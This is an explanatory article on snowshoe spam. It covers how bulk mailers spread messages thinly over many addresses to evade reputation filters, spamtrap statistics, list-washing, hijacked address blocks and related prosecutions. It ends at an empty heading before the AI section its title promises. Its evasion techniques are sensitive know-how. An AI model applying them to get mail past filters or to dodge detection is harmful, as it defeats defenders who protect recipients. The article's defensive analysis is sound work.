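# Snowshoe Spam: How Senders Spread Thinly Across Many Networks, How They Were Detected, and Whether AI Systems Could Hide the Same Way

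## What is snowshoe spam, and how does a mail server judge a sender?

Snowshoe spam is unsolicited bulk email that one sender spreads over many internet addresses and domain names, so that each carries only a little of it. Mail servers decide what to accept based largely on what a source has sent before, so they have little evidence against a source that has sent almost nothing. A snowshoe operator exploits this by sending from hundreds of such sources at once.

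Snowshoe spam is named after the footwear, which spreads a walker's weight over enough snow that the foot does not sink. Spamhaus' *Glossary of terms* uses this comparison in its definition, which says that the sender distributes spam over "many IPs and domains" to dilute reputation and evade filters. (An IP, or IP address, is the number that identifies a machine on the internet.) Spamhaus publishes lists of bad senders that mail servers can consult, and other writers on the subject often quote its wording. It defines spam as mail that is both unsolicited, meaning the recipient never gave verifiable permission, and bulk, meaning it is one of many messages with identical content, so an advertisement for a real shop can qualify.

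An earlier version of the definition, which a reader quoted in October 2009 in a discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, *Fighting "Snowshoe" Spam* (2009), also included frequent changes of address. Today's glossary has a separate entry for the fastest kind of rotation, hailstorm spam. Unlike a snowshoe sender, who keeps the volume from each address low, a hailstorm sender starts at full force from addresses with no earlier traffic. The sender stops after a few minutes, just as the filters react, and resumes from unrelated addresses.

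### One message, from connection to inbox

Mail passes between servers by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a short exchange of commands described in Spamhaus' *SMTP session phases*. When the sending server opens a connection, the receiving server learns the IP address at the other end before any commands are sent. That address is hard to forge because replies have to reach it, but the mail may originate elsewhere. Spamhaus' *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009) describes operators who kept their mailing software on one network and tunnelled its output to rented addresses on others, so that receivers saw and blocked only the rented addresses.

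An older IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers between 0 and 255. Consecutive addresses are grouped into blocks, and the number after a slash is how many leading bits all the addresses in a block share. A /24 fixes 24 bits and leaves 8 free, so it holds 2^8 = 256 addresses; a /23 holds 512. The newer IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, and the smallest block that a provider normally gives one customer is a /64, which holds 2^64 addresses, about 18 billion billion. A customer could send every message from a different address. Partly for this reason, Spamhaus lists IPv6 senders by the /64 or a larger block.

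Five regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to networks. Hosting providers, which rent out servers and the addresses they use, pass small pieces of these blocks to their customers. Registration records, often called Whois records, name the holder of a block or a domain. A receiver can therefore consider not just a single address but also the block around it, the network that carries it and the customer who is supposed to be using it, although the customer's name may be missing or invented.

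The first check is usually against a blocklist, a published list of addresses or domains with a bad record. Most blocklists work through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates names into addresses. To check 192.0.2.17, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers to get 17.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain to the end and looks up the resulting name. The lookup returns a code if the address is listed and a "no such name" error if it isn't. The query takes very little computing work, and Spamhaus' *DNSBLs and email filtering* recommends making it when the sender connects, because a server that refuses the message then doesn't have to download and scan it. Each receiver chooses which lists to consult and what to do about a match.

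Next the sending server sends a command called HELO, followed by its hostname. The receiver can use a reverse DNS lookup to find the hostname that belongs to the connecting IP address. Spamhaus advises dropping the connection if the two names differ. The commands MAIL FROM and RCPT TO then supply the return address and the recipient. No part of the message has arrived yet, but the receiver already has an IP address and up to three domain names to test, from the reverse DNS record, the HELO command and the return address. Spamhaus recommends refusing the message if any of these is on its domain blocklist, or if the domain in the HELO command or the reverse DNS record first appeared within the past 24 hours. If the domain in the return address is that new, Spamhaus recommends greylisting, which means temporarily rejecting the message and waiting to see whether the sender tries again.

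The DATA command then transfers the headers, including the sender's name as the reader will see it, and the body. Sender authentication applies at this stage, through three standards by which a domain shows that it authorised a message. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the domain publishes which servers may send for it. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC builds on both and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails. A spammer who owns a domain can authenticate its mail properly, so authentication doesn't show whether anybody wanted the message.

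The receiver can also check the domains behind links in the body, compare attachments with known malware, and score the wording. These checks take a lot of computing power, so busy servers are set up to block as much mail as possible before this stage. Messages that pass go to the inbox, and many that fail go to a junk folder. According to Spamhaus, most systems have closed the connection by then, so an honest sender gets no notice when the filter misjudges a message.

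Many of these checks rely on reputation, a receiver's running judgement of an address or domain based on what it has sent so far. Reader complaints and spamtraps both affect it. A spamtrap is an email address that never asked for any mail, so bulk mail that reaches it is evidence of spam. Its owner keeps it secret because a sender who knew about it would take it off the list and keep mailing everyone else.

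Cisco (2014), a company that sells network equipment and mail filters, traced one message that reached a spamtrap of SpamCop, a spam-reporting service, on 20 May 2014. The message was a French advertisement for fashion and home decoration. The only complaint on record against the sending address was for this message. Many other addresses in the same /24 also had one complaint each. They all belonged to hosts under a single domain, but a filter that looked up any one of them would have found a nearly clean history.

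### Botnets, honest mailers and the borders between them

The most basic spam comes in high volume from one address. Filters detect and block it easily, the journalist Kerner (2014) reported in *Snowshoe Spam–a New Type of Junk Email–Starting to Clog Inboxes*. All the evidence concerns that one address, and adding it to a blocklist stops all the spam.

Botnet spam is harder to stop at its source. A botnet is a network of computers that somebody has infected and controls remotely, mostly without the owners' knowledge, and it can spread mail over more machines than a snowshoe operator would want to rent. But most of those machines are on home connections with changing addresses, where hardly anyone runs a legitimate mail server, so a receiver can refuse whole ranges of home addresses and lose little legitimate mail. By December 2009, Spamhaus considered filtering of botnet spam "quite effective"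 and had turned to snowshoe spam as the next great problem, according to its *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (2009). Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which covers January to June, still lists spam among the uses of infected machines.

The snowshoe mail that Spamhaus described in 2009 comes from fixed addresses that the operator pays for. The servers give their hostnames correctly and run ordinary mail software. Greylisting works on bots because many of them never retry, but several Slashdot commenters pointed out that a snowshoe server requeues the message and tries again, as any normal mail server would. One added that the delay still helps because it gives other detection systems time to flag the sender. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of how well greylisting performed, but the mechanism they describe is sound.

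An internet provider wants a botnet gone because it steals service from the provider by infecting its customers. A snowshoe operator, however, is a paying customer, and Spamhaus complained that some providers were reluctant to enforce their own rules against such customers.

A snowshoe operation is hard to distinguish from an honest bulk mailer because it tries to pass for many small ones. *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters*, published by the email consultancy Word to the Wise in October 2009, compares the two. A company that really needs many addresses might ask its provider for a /23, which has 512 addresses, and register it under its own name. A snowshoe spammer might instead take 50 blocks of 8 or 16 addresses, scattered across the same provider, with no registration records or with plausible but fake company names. Those blocks total between 400 and 800 addresses, so the two senders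 may hold about the same number and differ in how the addresses are distributed and registered.

The honest company also uses only one or two domains, with numbered hostnames for its servers. The spammer uses hundreds, some named with random pairs of words such as "dreaming disposal", and hides their owner behind an anonymising service. Spamhaus similarly found in its own data that the address blocks and domains behind snowshoe mail had no visible owner, or belonged to small companies "that neither we nor anybody else has ever heard of".

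That description also fits most small companies. Word to the Wise's *What causes Spamhaus CSS listings* (2012) says that no specific line separates responsible mailing from snowshoeing, although it is usually clear when somebody is using an IP range to snowshoe. According to the Spamhaus glossary, senders are responsible for distinguishing themselves, and domains that behave indistinguishably from snowshoers "will unavoidably be treated like snowshoers".

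Legal compliance does not separate legitimate senders from snowshoe spammers either. Snowshoe spammers often complied with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which sets requirements for commercial email in the United States. One Slashdot commenter argued that anyone who does so is a legitimate mailer there. Cove's *Following the tracks*, a 2011 paper from the security company Sophos, lists compliance with the Act among the spammers' techniques for looking respectable, along with "list-washing", the removal of spamtraps and likely complainers from a mailing list. When filter operators call a sender legitimate, they mean that its recipients agreed to the mail. This test is stricter than the law's, and a receiving server cannot directly observe whether a sender meets it.

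Snowshoe spam is also hard to separate from botnet spam. On 15 August 2014 Cisco's researchers watched a campaign of fake invoices with a malicious PDF attached, which Schultz and Williams called "classic snowshoe spam" in *Snowshoe flurry*. They listed about 250 sending addresses, and most messages came from a different one. Many of the addresses had never sent mail before and lacked matching forward and reverse DNS, so the two researchers inferred that the senders were probably compromised machines. The campaign lasted about three hours and at one point made up almost 10% of all spam. Under Spamhaus's 2009 account, in which snowshoe spammers use paid, static addresses, this would count as botnet spam, and the short burst looks much like a hailstorm. Cisco defined snowshoe spam only by its spread across many addresses, with few messages from each. Estimates of how much snowshoe spam there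 is therefore depend on the definition used.

### How common it has been

Spamhaus wrote in February 2009 that snowshoe spamming had been around for many years, and that a few spammers in the United States had "honed the technique to a fine edge" during the previous year. The change was quick enough for people who ran filters to notice. In CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014), one of them recalls that their team had been used to shutting out each new trick as it came. In 2009, when the team blocked a domain or an address, five more seemed to be in use within minutes.

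Spamhaus estimated that snowshoe spamming made up 20 to 30% of all connections at "typical gTLD mail servers" as of February 2009. (A gTLD is a generic top-level domain, such as .com.) Only botnet spam took up more of the mail stream. Spamhaus did not explain in its post how it arrived at the range, which is a share of all connections, including legitimate ones, rather than a share of spam. By October Spamhaus had launched CSS, an automatic list of snowshoe addresses, and in December it reported that the quantity of snowshoe spam had been rising rapidly for some months.

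Snowshoe spam seemed like a large problem more because it got past filters than because of its volume. Cove wrote that for some organisations it made up the vast majority of the junk mail their filters missed. The 2016 survey *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* still ranked it among the biggest spam problems while botnet volumes fell, although its sources for that passage are from 2012 and 2013.

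The next figures came from Cisco's own sensor network and showed snowshoe spam growing from 7% of all spam in November 2013 to 15% in April 2014, as Kerner reported. Cisco's *2015 Annual Security Report* (2015) charts what appears to be the same rise of eight percentage points but ends it in June. The lower percentages do not show that snowshoe spam had declined since 2009, because Cisco measured a share of spam and Spamhaus a share of connections. Cisco also used a looser definition, so the two may not have been counting the same thing. Both organizations had products or lists to promote against the threat they were measuring. The doubling within Cisco's own series is more reliable, since the company presumably classified senders the same way throughout.

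Jaeson Schultz, the Cisco engineer who later co-wrote the account of the August campaign, told Kerner that economics was driving the growth. Honest mailers, he said, were cleaning up their lists and moving to stable, well-known addresses. That made everyone else easier to pick out, so spammers spread out their mail to keep it reaching inboxes.

These numbers are old, and no comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports* put spam of every kind at 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity* (2026) counts domain names that blocklists have reported for spam, so its figures aren't comparable either. The closest current measure is the size of the CSS list, which normally holds between 2 and 4 million entries and gains 300,000 to 400,000 every day, according to Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*. But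 the list now also includes hacked servers and careless marketers, and Spamhaus does not publish how many of the entries are snowshoe senders.

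## Why does spreading the mail defeat a filter that scores each address alone?

Spreading works against any filter that needs a certain amount of evidence about an address before blocking it. Many blocklists use such a rule. In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian describe the usual version, in which operators set up spamtraps and block any source that writes to more than a threshold number of them. Operators keep the threshold secret. MailChannels' *Fifty questions for Spamhaus with our answers*, an outsider's view of how Spamhaus works, explains that spammers could game a threshold they knew.

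The threshold is usually above one because honest senders hit traps too. If a customer mistypes an email address at a checkout, the shop's receipt can go to a trap. Spamhaus' *Problems seen in transactional messages* says the organization does not list sending addresses for one-off messages of this kind, even if they reach a few traps.

### A campaign in numbers

Suppose a campaign sends one message to each of M recipients, divides the messages evenly among N sending addresses, and a fraction p of the recipients are spamtraps. The expected number of trap hits is pM, however many addresses the campaign uses, but the expected number per address is only λ = pM/N. If hits fall independently and at random, the count for each address follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that an address hits at least one trap is then 1 − exp(−λ), and the chance that it hits two or more is 1 − (1 + λ)exp(−λ).

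With 10 million messages and one trap per 100,000 recipients, the campaign takes about 100 hits. The table shows how they fall.

| Sending addresses | Messages from each | Expected hits on each | Addresses with any hit | Addresses with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 63 | 26 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 91 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 98 | 2 |

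A list that blocks an address at its second hit would catch all ten addresses in the top row and about 2 of the 2,000 in the bottom row. The two campaigns differ even more in the share of mail blocked, because each address can send until its second hit. If listing were instant and every receiver used the list, it would stop about 80% of the mail from the ten-address campaign and 0.04% from the 2,000-address one.

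Real operators sometimes spread their mail less thinly than this. In February 2009 Spamhaus quoted an offer to spammers of nine /24 blocks, each with the bandwidth for 8 million messages a day, or about 31,000 per address. At the trap rate in the example, each address would hit a trap about once every three days, but its block would hit traps 80 times a day.

### Adding the hits up

Now suppose the 2,000 addresses lie in eight blocks of 250, each almost a full /24. Each block would get an average of 12.5 hits, so a defender who counts by block will see all eight stand out. The chance that a given block gets fewer than three hits is about 1 in 3,000.

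One mail administrator who commented on CircleID's article used a similar rule, blocking a whole /24 for 15 days when three or more of its addresses had slipped past the administrator's other filters and then appeared on public blocklists. A rule that blocked each /24 at its third trap hit would stop about three quarters of the mail in the example.

Spreading the mail therefore divides the evidence without removing it. Spamhaus made much the same point in December 2009, when it wrote that spammers who wanted to keep reaching millions of mailboxes would keep showing up in its systems. All 100 hits are on record, but the defender has no reason to combine them until something links the sources to one operator. That link can be shared infrastructure, as in Cisco's *Walking in a Winter Wonderland*, or closeness in the address space.

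An operator can weaken the second kind of link by renting smaller blocks. The spammer in Word to the Wise's comparison held scattered blocks of 8 or 16 addresses. If the 2,000 addresses came in blocks of 8, the 250 blocks would average 0.4 hits each, and only about 15 would have two or more. With blocks of 16, about 24 of the 125 blocks would.

Researchers in the 2000s disagreed about how much the closeness of sending addresses could reveal. For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster collected over 10 million messages in about 18 months at a domain with no real users, and found that most came from a few regions of the address space. They suggested blocking ranges as well as single addresses. But Virus Bulletin's *Spamming botnets* (2009), which used about 2 million spam messages, reported a "worrying trend" of bots spreading widely across the address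 space. Both studies were mainly about botnets, whose owners take whatever machines they can infect, whereas a snowshoe operator can choose where to rent.

### What a lower threshold costs

The defender could also block an address at its first trap hit. But if the example also included a million small honest senders, in 4,000 address blocks of 250, each averaging 0.01 accidental trap hits over the same period, some of them would be blocked too. The 0.01 rate is invented, but any rate above zero creates the same problem.

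| Rule | Spammer's addresses blocked, of 2,000 | Honest addresses blocked, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address at 1 hit | 98 | 9,950 |
| Block an address at 2 hits | 2 | 50 |
| Block a group of 250 at 6 hits | 1,970 | 42,000 |
| Block a group of 250 at 8 hits | 1,860 | 4,250 |
| Block a group of 250 at 10 hits | 1,600 | 280 |

Whether the filter counts hits by address or by group, a lower threshold catches more of the spammer's addresses and more honest ones. Counting by group gives a much better tradeoff, because an honest group averages only 2.5 hits and rarely reaches 10. However, wrongly flagging a group blocks 250 senders at once.

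The bargain also depends on the spammer filling whole blocks. The CircleID article gives a first-hand account of spammers taking about 50 of the 256 addresses in a /24 so that a filtering team could not block all of it. In the example, this would spread the 2,000 addresses over 40 blocks and add 2.5 hits to each, about as many as a legitimate block gets by accident. Blocking all 40 would cut off more than 8,000 other addresses.

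Some of the article's readers thought the benefit justified the damage. One argued that honest customers who lose their mail will press the hosting provider to remove the spammer, which the receiver can't do. Another agreed that this works but pointed out that the receiver's own users lose the same mail. The administrator with the 15-day rule reduced the harm by checking lists of trusted senders first.

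This trade-off predates the rise of snowshoe spam. *Spam filter analysis* tested a filter that counted how much of the recent mail came from each host. With a high enough threshold, the filter blocked no legitimate messages, but it let through a great deal of spam, and a spammer could avoid it by sending through several relays at once. *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set* (2012) describes blocklists that catch less spam in order to avoid false positives. These blocklists mainly stop repeat spammers, and almost no address in a well-spread campaign is one.

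Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2009), in *Improving Spam Blacklisting Through Dynamic Thresholding and Speculative Aggregation*, argue that stealthier spam makes the tension worse, and that receivers should set thresholds using information about their own mail instead of one global judgement. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2010), in *On Network-level Clusters for Spam Detection*, halved the amount of missed spam by grouping addresses into carefully chosen clusters, without increasing false positives.

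The damage to honest mail also looks smaller when counted in messages instead of senders. On the university network that Sinha and colleagues monitored for *Shades of Grey*, over about ten days in June 2008, ten hosts sent 80% of the legitimate mail, while the ten largest spam sources sent less than 10% of the spam. A receiver that treats small, unknown sources harshly may therefore lose few wanted messages, though the legitimate senders among those sources could still have much of their mail blocked.

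### How thin is thin enough?

Statisticians have studied how to detect many signals that are each too weak to stand out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey into a method that counts how many sources look mildly suspicious and compares the total with what chance would produce. Among a million honest senders, about 50,000 should cross a line that each has a 5% chance of crossing. If 51,000 cross it, the excess is more than four standard deviations, and something is probably wrong even though no individual sender stands out.

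Donoho and Jin consider n sources, of which about n^(1−β) are bad, with each bad source's score raised by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, reliable detection requires r to be greater than β − 1/2. (For larger β, the bound is (1 − √(1 − β))².) Below that boundary, every method fails. With a million sources and β = 0.6, there are about 250 bad ones, and the boundary is a rise of about 1.7 standard deviations each. The highest honest score would be around 5 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. The theorem holds in the limit of very large n, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that a campaign can be detectable as a whole even when its addresses are far too faint to detect individually.

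Detecting that a campaign exists is easier than identifying its addresses, and a blocklist requires the addresses. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) works out the theory for counts like trap hits. When the bad sources outnumber the square root of the total number of sources, tests that add up evidence from every source work well, while a test of the single largest count has "hardly any power". The example falls in this range, with 2,000 bad sources against a square root of about 1,000. But the results assume that each source averages at least one background hit. A defender with much sparser data would first have to merge sources into groups, and would need some way to choose the groups.

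Spreading still helps the spammer a little even after the defender has found the right group. If honest addresses average b accidental hits each, a group of N will average Nb hits, with a standard deviation of √(Nb). The campaign stays equally hard to notice only if its pM hits grow no faster than √N. With four times as many addresses, the spammer can therefore send twice as much mail, compared with four times as much against a filter that scores each address alone.

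The same law appears in steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary files such as photographs. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a file with four times as many elements can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) describes senders who spread a message over many images and detectors who combine clues from all of them. It cites a finding that detectors can combine the clues better if they know how the sender spread the message.

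### Cleaner lists and fresh addresses

Spreading leaves pM unchanged, but list-washing removes traps from the list, which lowers p. If washing removed nine tenths of the traps in the example, the campaign would hit traps 10 times instead of 100. Each of the eight blocks would average 1.25 hits, half as many as an honest block.

Washing also does more than adding sending addresses to defeat a filter that blocks an address at its second hit. When hits are rare, the number of sending addresses with two or more is about (pM)²/(2N). Using ten times as many addresses divides that number by 10, while a tenfold drop in p divides it by 100. In 2009 Spamhaus reported that some hosting providers had trouble collecting evidence against snowshoe customers, possibly because the customers had washed most of the reporting addresses off their lists.

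Spammers can't easily remove every trap from their lists, though. Jalonen (2026) points out in *Spamtraps Aren't a Hygiene Problem* that many traps accept mail and never generate a complaint, so the sender gets no sign that anything is wrong. Spamhaus also describes "live traps", the working addresses of real people who use the unsolicited mail they receive to make blocking decisions. Defenders can also keep adding traps. Hansteen (2025), who runs a mail-filtering project, counted 5,620,384 in August 2025, although the count doesn't show how many of them are on any spammer's list.

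Filter operators also use evidence other than traps. Atkins (2019), in *Spamtraps Are Overblown… by Senders*, argues that they often use traps to confirm a decision already prompted by complaints and readers' behaviour, and that removing every trap from a list won't stop the blocks. In the model, p should therefore cover every recipient whose reaction counts against the sender. A spammer who removes everyone who has complained still can't remove the people who are about to complain.

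An operator who replaces addresses quickly still leaves evidence against each one, but it arrives too late. If a list needs two days to add an address and the operator uses each address for one day, every entry is correct but blocks nothing. Sophos' *Snowshoe Spam is on the Rise* (2014) describes "hit-and-run" spam, sent from addresses that each produced one short burst and never appeared again. *In the Eye of the Hailstorm*, by Dohrmann, Rodriguez and Schultz, treats hailstorm spam as an evolution of the snowshoe technique.

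In *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala measured how long blacklists took to list spamming addresses in March 2007. About 10% of the addresses that sent spam to their 115 domains on a given day had never appeared there before. At one of two trap domains, 35% of the spam came from addresses that neither Spamhaus nor SpamCop listed at the time, and the addresses behind 20% of it were still unlisted a month later. The figures for the other domain were 10% and 8.5%. Most addresses that were eventually listed had gone unlisted for about two weeks. Much of this spam came from botnets, and the study predates Spamhaus' CSS list, so the delays are a poor guide to later years.

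*Shades of Grey* found a similar pattern among 67,442 sources that all four blocklists it tested had missed. Only 100 of them sent 20 or more spam messages to the university, and at least 80% were active there for just one second. Some may have sent far more mail elsewhere.

Word to the Wise notes that receivers treat mail from new network space with suspicion, so a sender who keeps moving will rarely reach the inbox. Some operators also couldn't move quickly. The sellers of the nine /24 blocks promised to replace a blocked one only after at least 60 days.

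### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that hits are independent, but traps often cluster. Ramachandran and Feamster's trap domain accepted mail for any username, so one domain could account for many entries on a list. If an operator gave each sending address its own set of domains, the 100 hits might come in ten clumps of ten. About ten addresses would then take ten hits each, and a filter that scores each address alone would catch all ten instead of two, while the other 1,990 would have clean records. Counting by block would become less reliable, because about two of the eight blocks would have no hits.

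Spreading the mail evenly across addresses is the best case for the spammer. Ramachandran and colleagues found that 15% of spamming addresses sent about half the spam on a typical day. If the mail in the example were distributed that way, between four and five addresses would have two or more hits, roughly double the number under even spreading, and most of them would be among the busiest senders.

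Traps are not a random sample of recipients either. An industry working group's definitions, republished by the regional internet registry LACNIC, distinguish retired addresses that have become traps from "pristine" ones that nobody ever used. Mail to a retired address usually indicates an old or badly kept list, while mail to a pristine one often means the sender harvested or guessed addresses. Word to the Wise's *What Spamtraps Tell Us* (2025) gives the example of a salesperson who guesses a name and writes to an address that never existed. So p depends on where a list came from. A spammer with a fresh list of real addresses may hit almost no traps, while an honest shop that mails ten-year-old customer records may hit several.

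Finally, the total of 100 hits helps only someone who can see all of them. Ramachandran and colleagues complained that domains did not share their evidence, so a source could send a little to many domains without looking suspicious to any. If ten receivers each held ten of the hits and shared nothing, each would see an average of 1.25 per block, no more than after a thorough washing. A blocklist with traps at many domains can recover some of the total, and Spamhaus says it began to cross-reference its traps more closely around December 2012.

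## Where did spammers get so many addresses, and what did they cost?

Snowshoe spammers need thousands of addresses to send from. The operators that Spamhaus described in 2009 rented theirs from hosting providers, usually under other names. Court cases from the following decade show that spammers also took over blocks of addresses their owners weren't using, and that a hosting company invented other companies to get blocks from a registry. Since then, a legal market has developed in which almost any business can lease a block by the month.

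### Brokers, shell companies and relays

On 25 November 2009, a member of NANOG, a mailing list for people who run North American networks, wrote that a customer had turned its /24, a block of 256 addresses, into a spam source. Most of the addresses had hostnames under suspicious domains. The domains in the messages all forwarded to one website, which listed a PO box as its address and had a single unsubscribe link. Steve Linford, the founder of Spamhaus, replied the next day in *I got a live one!* (Linford, 2009). He called this a "classic snowshoe spam setup" and explained how such operations got their addresses.

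By his account, the operator contacts an internet provider, poses as a broker of address space and buys a lot of it. The operator then has the space registered in small pieces, mostly /24s, to a long series of anonymous shell companies in Wyoming and Delaware, with rented UPS mailboxes for offices. The operator fills each block with newly registered nonsense domains and connects to it through a tunnel, which carries traffic from a machine elsewhere and hides that machine's location. Almost every address in the block ends up with mailing software and a web page containing only an unsubscribe box.

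The shell companies did little to protect a single block, since a filter can count trap hits across a /24 regardless of who rents it. But they made it harder to see that ten blocks had the same tenant. They were also easy to replace. Spamhaus wrote in February 2009 that American corporations were cheap and that anyone could set one up with pseudonymous information. Snowshoe spammers frequently changed the company name and mailbox printed in their messages, which made the law harder to enforce against them.

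Linford described mailing software running on nearly every rented address, whereas the operators in Spamhaus's February article kept theirs elsewhere and used the rented addresses only as relays. Operators may well have done both. Relaying protected the part of the business that was hardest to rebuild, because if a blocklist caught the rented range, the operator could change a setting and send the same mail through another one. Spamhaus therefore asked providers who discovered a snowshoe customer to find out where the tunnelled traffic was coming from before cutting the customer off.

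By then some companies specialised in supplying address ranges for tunnelled mail, so an operator didn't need to arrange the rentals. Spamhaus compared these companies to "bulletproof" hosts, which keep a customer's website online regardless of complaints.

### Why a paid host was slow to act

Snowshoe operators paid rent, which gave hosts a reason to delay removing them that didn't exist with botnets. Spamhaus did not think technical difficulty caused most of the delay. It said botnet spam persisted because providers found it hard to deal with, but responsible providers seemed "perfectly capable" of preventing, detecting and removing snowshoe spammers. Its complaint was informed, but Spamhaus was in a long quarrel with the slower providers and gave no figures for how long they took.

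Resellers gave an excuse to hosts that were reluctant to act. If a host sold space to a reseller who rented it to a spammer, the reseller could say that the spammer was only the customer of a customer. The host would then remove the spammer but keep the reseller, who was free to bring in another spammer.

Hosts that acted against spammers could lose a lot of business. Peter Holden, who owned the Oklahoma host Hostwinds, built a lucrative company that catered mainly to spammers and later worked aggressively to keep them off his network. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity titled its 2015 article about him "Like Cutting Off a Limb to Save the Body".

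A spammer removed by one network could sign up with another under a false name. In December 2016 a federal grand jury in Chicago indicted Michael Persaud, whom Spamhaus ranked among the world's ten worst spammers, on ten counts of wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Alleged Cyber Spammer Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges* uses the term "snowshoe spamming", which is unusual in an official document. Prosecutors alleged that Persaud sent well over a million messages through at least nine networks, after falsely promising each that he would not use it for spam. When some of them ended his lease, he allegedly signed up with others under an alias, in some cases supported by a false driver's licence and a debit card. He earned a commission on each sale the mail produced.

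Sophos dated the alleged sending to between 2012 and 2015, and a million messages is very little for that period. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Persaud told the FBI agents who searched his home that he could send that many in under 15 minutes. He maintained that his business was legitimate and complied with the CAN-SPAM Act, and he pleaded not guilty. Neither prosecutors nor the press seem to have published the outcome of the case.

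### The price of a block in 2009

The best evidence of the price is an offer Spamhaus quoted in February 2009 of nine /24 blocks, spread over at least five providers, for $70,875 a month. The sellers would replace a block only if Spamhaus had listed it, so they evidently considered a block worthless once it was listed.

Nine /24s hold 2,304 addresses (9 × 256), so at $70,875 a month, each address cost about $31. If each block sent the full 8 million messages a day, the nine blocks would send 72 million a day, or 2.16 billion in a 30-day month, at a cost of about 3.3 US cents per thousand messages. A spammer who earned one $33 commission per million messages would cover that cost.

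That figure is the minimum. The rent on an address is the same however little mail it sends, so a more cautious operator, who sends less from each address, pays more per message.

| Messages per address per day | Messages per month from nine blocks | Cost per thousand messages |
|---|---|---|
| 31,250 | 2.16 billion | 3.3 cents |
| 5,000 | 346 million | 21 cents |
| 1,000 | 69 million | $1.03 |
| 100 | 6.9 million | $10.25 |

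Sending fewer messages from each address therefore raised the cost per message proportionally. The table's figures also apply only if every message arrives. If filters stopped nine tenths of the mail, each thousand messages delivered would cost ten times as much. We can't tell from one quoted offer what most spammers paid, and the seller may have exaggerated the bandwidth, but these costs show why an operator would want addresses for less than $31 a month.

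### Adconion and the hijacked blocks

Adconion Direct was an online advertising company whose clients included Adidas, AT&T and Fidelity. Some of its employees got addresses by hijacking blocks of them, which means using the blocks without permission from the organisations that held them.

Hijacking is possible because the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the address blocks they carry, does not check whether a network has a right to those blocks. Other networks send traffic for the blocks toward the network that announced them. Hosting companies therefore ask customers who bring their own blocks to provide a letter of authorisation from the registered holder.

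The Adconion employees forged these letters, according to *Spammers plead guilty, company forfeits $4.9 million* (2022), a release from the IRS's criminal investigators. They used blocks registered to eleven entities. They sent hosting companies letters with fake letterheads and forged signatures, using email accounts that impersonated the holders' real or fictitious staff. Prosecutors said Hostwinds was among the companies the employees deceived. To keep the mail from being traced to Adconion, the employees used trade names, virtual offices and false personal names that Adconion provided. The advertisements they sent included "iPhone4S Promos" and a campaign called "BigBeautifulWomen".

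Prosecutors alleged that they bought some of the blocks from Daniel Dye, a former system administrator for a well-known spam company. They also leased more than 65,000 addresses in 2013 from Inspiring Networks, a Dutch firm. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that a South African investigation later named this firm as a major beneficiary of about four million addresses that an employee of AFRINIC, the African registry, had siphoned off. AFRINIC reportedly took back the block Adconion had leased.

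Between December 2010 and September 2014, the scheme used more than 500,000 hijacked addresses to send over 10 billion messages. Both figures are minimums, but dividing them gives an average of about 20,000 messages per address for the whole period. An address in the 2009 offer could send more than that in a day. With one spamtrap per 100,000 recipients, as in the earlier example, each address would average 0.2 trap hits over the whole period, and fewer than 2% of addresses would have two or more. A fully used /24 would have about 51.

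An average doesn't show when the employees sent the mail. An address that sent 15 messages a day for nearly four years would have the same total as one that sent 20,000 in an afternoon and then stopped. Many addresses were probably closer to the second pattern, since the employees' job was to find fresh addresses as filters blocked the old ones.

Adconion agreed to forfeit $4,939,526 as the proceeds of the fraud, which comes to about 49 cents per thousand messages, or $10 per address. At the 2009 price of $31 a month, $10 would have rented an address for roughly ten days. Adconion may have earned more than it forfeited, and the 2009 price included bandwidth that the company had to buy separately. Even so, it would have been hard to profit from such thinly used addresses at that price. Buying them outright would have cost about $5 million, because a block of 65,000 was worth roughly $650,000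 at the time.

The criminal case took much longer than the spamming. Prosecutors charged four employees in October 2018 with conspiracy, wire fraud and electronic mail fraud, all felonies. The trial opened on 23 May 2022, but a surge of COVID interrupted it after the opening statements. In early June, before it resumed, three defendants pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the CAN-SPAM Act, punishable by up to a year in custody and a $100,000 fine. Under their plea agreements, each would do 100 hours of community service and pay a fine of up to that maximum. The fourth accepted a deferred prosecution, which required a period of probation and a $50,000 payment to a fund for crime victims. Judge Gonzalo Curiel was due to sentence the three on 3 October 2022, but no published account seems to report the sentences he imposed.

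If all three paid the full fine, the four men's payments would total $350,000. That is 3.5 cents per thousand messages, about what the sellers in 2009 charged to send that many. The US attorney said these were the country's first charges under the CAN-SPAM Act's provision against sending spam from hijacked addresses.

In 2014, before the indictment, Adconion's subsidiary Blackstar Media sued Spamhaus for defamation after Spamhaus put Blackstar at the top of its list of the ten worst spammers. Blackstar later dropped the suit and agreed to pay Spamhaus's legal costs.

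### Micfo and the invented companies

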